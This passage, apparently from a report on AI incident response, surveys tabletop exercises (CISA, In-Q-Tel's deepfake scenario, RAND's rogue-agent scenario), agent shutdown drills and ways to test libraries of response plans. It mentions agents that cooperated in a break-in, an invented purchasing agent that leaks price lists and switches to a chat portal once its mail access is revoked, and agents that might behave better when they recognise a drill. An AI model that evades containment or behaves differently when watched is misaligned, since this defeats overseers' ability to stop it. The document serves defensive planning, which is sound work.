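CISA published the resulting playbook in January 2025. The drafts are not public, but the emphasis seems to have moved from responding to incidents together to sharing information since CISA announced its plans in June 2024. The planned "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" was to help government and companies coordinate their response to incidents. The published "AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook" guides companies on voluntarily sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities, and explains what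 CISA may do with that information.

CISA credits the exercises with refining the playbook but did not announce which passages changed, or why. The press release on the first exercise includes praise from ten companies, none of which mentions anything that went wrong. Press releases don't usually report problems, but a list of where players got stuck would help other playbook writers more than the praise does. CISA has posted the first scenario for others to reuse.

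### In-Q-Tel's deepfake exercise

In-Q-Tel and the law firm Luminos.Law wrote an exercise about an AI tool that malfunctions without any attacker. Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Deepfakes*, describe a session at the National Defense University in September 2023. (Brennan is the In-Q-Tel researcher Brennen, under the journal's spelling.)

In one exercise, which lasted a little over 90 minutes, players acted as the AI incident response team of an American intelligence agency. Each had one of seven roles, including data scientist, senior analyst, lawyer and deputy director. In the scenario, analysts had used a tool called FakeFinder to judge whether a politically explosive video was genuine, and a report then alleged that the tool performed badly. A moderator introduced complications, known as injects, including signs that China was about to invade Taiwan.

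The scenario builds on a real weakness in deepfake detectors. In 2021 In-Q-Tel tested several and found one that was six times more likely to label a real video as fake if it showed an East Asian face than if it showed a White one.

The group decided to pass on the intelligence and was wrong. Colonel Lisa Pagano-Wallace, who played the senior analyst, had tried to delay the decision so that human analysts could check the video. She says she also tried to make sure that any error would be blamed on the tool and not her team, which put her in conflict with the data scientist. She thought the players decided slowly partly because they didn't know one another. A playbook can't remove such conflicts, but a containment plan agreed before the tool came into use, such as "two analysts check every result until someone has tested the tool", would have left less to argue about.

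Brennen lists nine topics that a response policy should address. Exercises like this one could check several of them, including who makes decisions, how staff reproduce and verify an incident, and whether to keep watching a faulty system or stop it.

The published evidence for the exercise consists of reflections by two students, who also co-authored the article. They describe what they learned in useful detail, but nobody scored the group's decisions or compared the group with one that hadn't rehearsed.

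### Rehearsing for agents that nobody instructed

Several recent exercises were about attacks or misuse. The French cybersecurity agency ran one at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 (ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025)). Attackers took up hidden positions before play began, and the scenario included poisoned training data and a backdoor. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members while criminals exploited a government-backed AI model.

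Two exercises came closer to a control incident. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (*Infinite Potential*, 2025) ran one scenario four times at the research organisation RAND. Players acted as the President's top national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. Many doubted that the government could respond effectively once the agents had spread so widely, and they asked for a detailed plan to be in place before any such crisis.

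Attribution matters a great deal when choosing between retaliating against a country and working with it, but less when keeping a power grid running, because operators can protect the grid's function before they identify the cause, as reactor crews do. An exercise could test this by having players write down, before the moderator reveals more, which actions they would take no matter who was responsible.

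The other exercise, in April 2025, began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory (Institute for Security and Technology, *Responding to the Unknown*, 2025). One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that no plan or manual existed for any of these contingencies and that a comprehensive one seemed impossible. He is probably right about a comprehensive plan, but a library of segments only has to cover some of the tasks.

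In both exercises, the players take government roles. The engineers who would have to cut off an agent have less published material to rehearse with, though the laboratories do hold their own exercises. OpenAI says its teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, but that statement does not include what the teams found.

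NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) recommends drills and simulations of control incidents that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting.

### Drills that can fail

A stand-down drill tests a step in a response plan by carrying it out. According to *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, a November 2026 commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they are doing nothing and can no longer reach any system. It has to do this while the agents are working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group does. In the July 2026 break-in, for example, supposedly isolated agents cooperated.

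Ordering a model to stop is not enough if the software that connects it to files, accounts and tools still lets it act. As a drill, the online shop with the runaway refunds could start ten copies of its agent in a test account, order them to stop in the middle of a task, and then try every credential they held. If any credential still works, the shop has failed the drill. Staff should run the drill unannounced, since an agent might behave better if it recognises one, and check the accounts instead of asking the agents whether they stopped.

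NIST, NSA and CISA advise setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. A developer could test its channel by asking a colleague at another organisation to send in a mock report, then timing how long the report takes to reach someone who can act.

Such times should be compared with a deadline. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. That average serves roughly the same purpose as CHARADE's forecast of when the fire will arrive. If finding the person authorised to revoke a credential takes ten minutes, the playbook is too slow for an average attack. In its alert of 30 November 2026, CISA urges organisations to decide beforehand who may contain an attack and to exercise their plans regularly.

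### Whether exercises improve real responses

There is little evidence that AI exercises work, and most of it is what participants said right after taking part. No published study seems to have followed AI responders from an exercise to a real incident. Participants can feel more confident without becoming more capable, or feel less confident after a useful failure, as the students at the National Defense University might have.

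In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley quotes security researcher Brian Donohue, who thinks many organisations hold exercises because they heard it was a good idea and end up with "no real measurable outcome". Other practitioners Hurley cites recommend setting success criteria beforehand, such as response time and whether staff alert the right people. One suggested objective for technical teams is to follow the written procedure while noting every improvised action. Those notes would be good material for a case library because they show where the stored steps were insufficient.

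The older evidence for rehearsal comes from individual real responses. Siegel credits earlier training for the speed of planning in Mogadishu, and New York's drills helped its agencies rebuild their operations centre. But organisations that rehearse may also be better staffed and better led, so a good response doesn't prove that the exercise helped. The simulator series at the Paks nuclear plant is a better model for measurement because its researchers counted wrong decisions at each step, though they measured performance in a simulator rather than in an accident.

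A fair trial would assign teams at random to an exercise or to ordinary work, then give all of them the same unfamiliar simulated incident some months later. The main result would be the effect size:

effect size = difference between the two groups' averages ÷ standard deviation

Suppose teams without the exercise take 60 minutes on average to contain the incident and exercised teams take 45, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The effect size is 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 ÷ (effect size)² teams per group, or 64 here, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

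No AI exercise has come near that size. The 150 or so specialists at CISA's two exercises would make 21 teams of seven. With ten teams in each group, a trial would reliably detect only an effect of about 1.3 standard deviations, equivalent to cutting the time from 60 minutes to about 22, and would probably miss smaller improvements that are still worthwhile.

Language models could make exercises easier to repeat. In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, Smith and VanderVeen describe In-Q-Tel software in which models play open-ended war games with or against people. A team could run one scenario a hundred times with a playbook and a hundred times without it. The results would show how models use the playbook, but people who are tired or in conflict with one another may use it differently.

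### A withheld-incident test, step by step

Builders can test a library of plan segments without waiting for a new incident by withholding a past one from it. Weather and climate researchers call testing a method on past events hindcasting, and McGregor listed it among topics for NIST to consider, along with common data fields for incident reports.

1. Choose an incident and remove everything that came from it. The AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, or three or four per incident, and all the reports on the chosen incident have to go. So do any stored segments whose origin is that incident, and any corrections that people made to other segments because of it.
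2. Have people who know the incident well list the tasks it required. They should include a task only if responders had the information at the time to see that it was necessary. They should also list what was needed, which may differ from what the responders did.
3. Rewrite the first alert without names or outcome, and keep the remaining facts ready for planners who ask for them.
4. Have one team write a plan with the library and another team write one without it.
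5. Give both plans to scorers who know neither the outcome nor which team wrote which plan. They compare each plan with the list of tasks.
6. Play each plan out with a facilitator, who announces the consequences. An expert then corrects the plan until it would have worked.

Public entries contain little about the response, so the second step requires research or a company's own records. The drawback of well-documented public incidents, such as the July 2026 break-in, is that nearly all qualified planners will have heard of them.

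The incident may also have appeared in the training data of a language model used as a planner, in which case removing it from the library achieves little. The tester can use a model whose training ended before the incident, or ask the model about the incident beforehand and discard the test if it answers correctly.

### Four measures

tasks covered = needed tasks that the first plan carries out ÷ all needed tasks

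wrong retrievals = segments taken from the library that served no needed task or had a failed precondition ÷ all segments taken from it

edits needed = (steps changed + steps deleted + steps added) ÷ steps in the corrected plan

time to containment = moment the harm stops − moment of the first alert

The third measure compares the stored segments with the corrected plan, so a team can't score well by leaving a bad segment alone. A plan written from scratch scores 1, because every step is an addition.

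In this invented example, a company's AI purchasing agent starts emailing confidential price lists to rival suppliers during negotiations. The team without the library of plan segments only switches the agent off.

| Needed task | Plan with the library | Plan without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent's outgoing mail | Yes, adapting "suspend payment rights" | Yes |
| Close its other route to suppliers, a chat portal | No | Yes |
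| Copy prompts, logs and memory | Yes | No, switching off wiped the memory |
| Find out who received the lists | Yes, with a new step | Yes |
| Ask them to delete the lists | Yes, with a new step | Yes |
| Tell the suppliers whose prices leaked | Yes, adapting "notify customers" | No |
| Hand the negotiations to staff | Yes | Yes |
| Find the cause before restarting | No | No |

The library team took five segments containing 13 steps. One segment, for resetting staff passwords after a break-in, was useless because nobody had broken in. The team and the expert deleted its three steps, changed four others and added four new ones, which produced a working plan of 14 steps.

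| Measure | With the library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks covered | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 | 5 ÷ 8 = 0.63 |
| Wrong retrievals | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 | Not applicable |
| Edits needed | (4 + 3 + 4) ÷ 14 = 0.79 | 14 ÷ 14 = 1 |
| Time to containment | 40 minutes | 8 minutes |

The library looks better on the tasks and the edits, but it did worse at containment. The team using it revoked the agent's mail permission after 18 minutes, but the agent moved to the chat portal, which the team took another 22 minutes to close. If the agent sent a list every four minutes, about ten lists went out, compared with two for the team that switched the agent off. Averaging the four measures would hide this difference. The scorers should mark some tasks as critical in advance and report separately whether they were carried out under the plan, much as SiN separates preconditions from preferences.

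The builders can also use the result to improve the library. The segment for suspending one permission needs a warning that an agent may have other routes, and the library needs a segment that closes all of them at once without wiping the agent's memory.

One withheld incident is weak evidence of how well a library works. If its plans contain 15 of 20 such incidents in time, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

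### Removing a whole kind of incident

Withholding a single incident is often too easy a test. If a tester removes one extortion call that used a cloned voice, many similar calls remain, and the search only has to find the nearest one. A good score then shows that the search works, but not that anyone can assemble a plan for a new kind of incident.

The harder test removes every incident of the same kind before planning. The figures in this table are again invented.

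| Kind of incident | Number in library | Tasks covered, one incident removed | Tasks covered, whole kind removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice scams | 40 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Robotaxi failures | 30 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Chatbots giving false advice | 20 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Agents acting without instruction | 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Averaged over the 100 incidents, the library covers 0.88 of the tasks when the tester removes one incident at a time and 0.53 when the tester removes every incident of the same kind. The second figure is the better guide to coverage of a novel incident. The first also depends heavily on the many scams, so a tester should report each kind separately. Jiang and colleagues did not report the kinds separately for the attacks unfamiliar to STAIR.

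The result of a withheld-incident test depends on how the tester defines a kind of incident. A test that withholds every incident in which an AI system acted without instruction should also withhold the plan segments written from those incidents. It should keep the general segment for revoking a stolen password, because any security team would have it during a real incident, and removing it would make the test unrealistic.

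Cutting the library off at a date avoids some of that judgement. For the July 2026 break-in, the tester would keep only what existed on 30 June, which also excludes the October guidance. The remaining library may still contain near-duplicates from earlier years, so it makes sense to report both tests.

Search programs will probably retrieve more wrong segments when a whole kind of incident is withheld, because many return the nearest segment however poor the match. The test should therefore include tasks that no remaining segment suits, and score "nothing fits" as the right answer. EpiPlanAgent, for example, has no option to give that answer.
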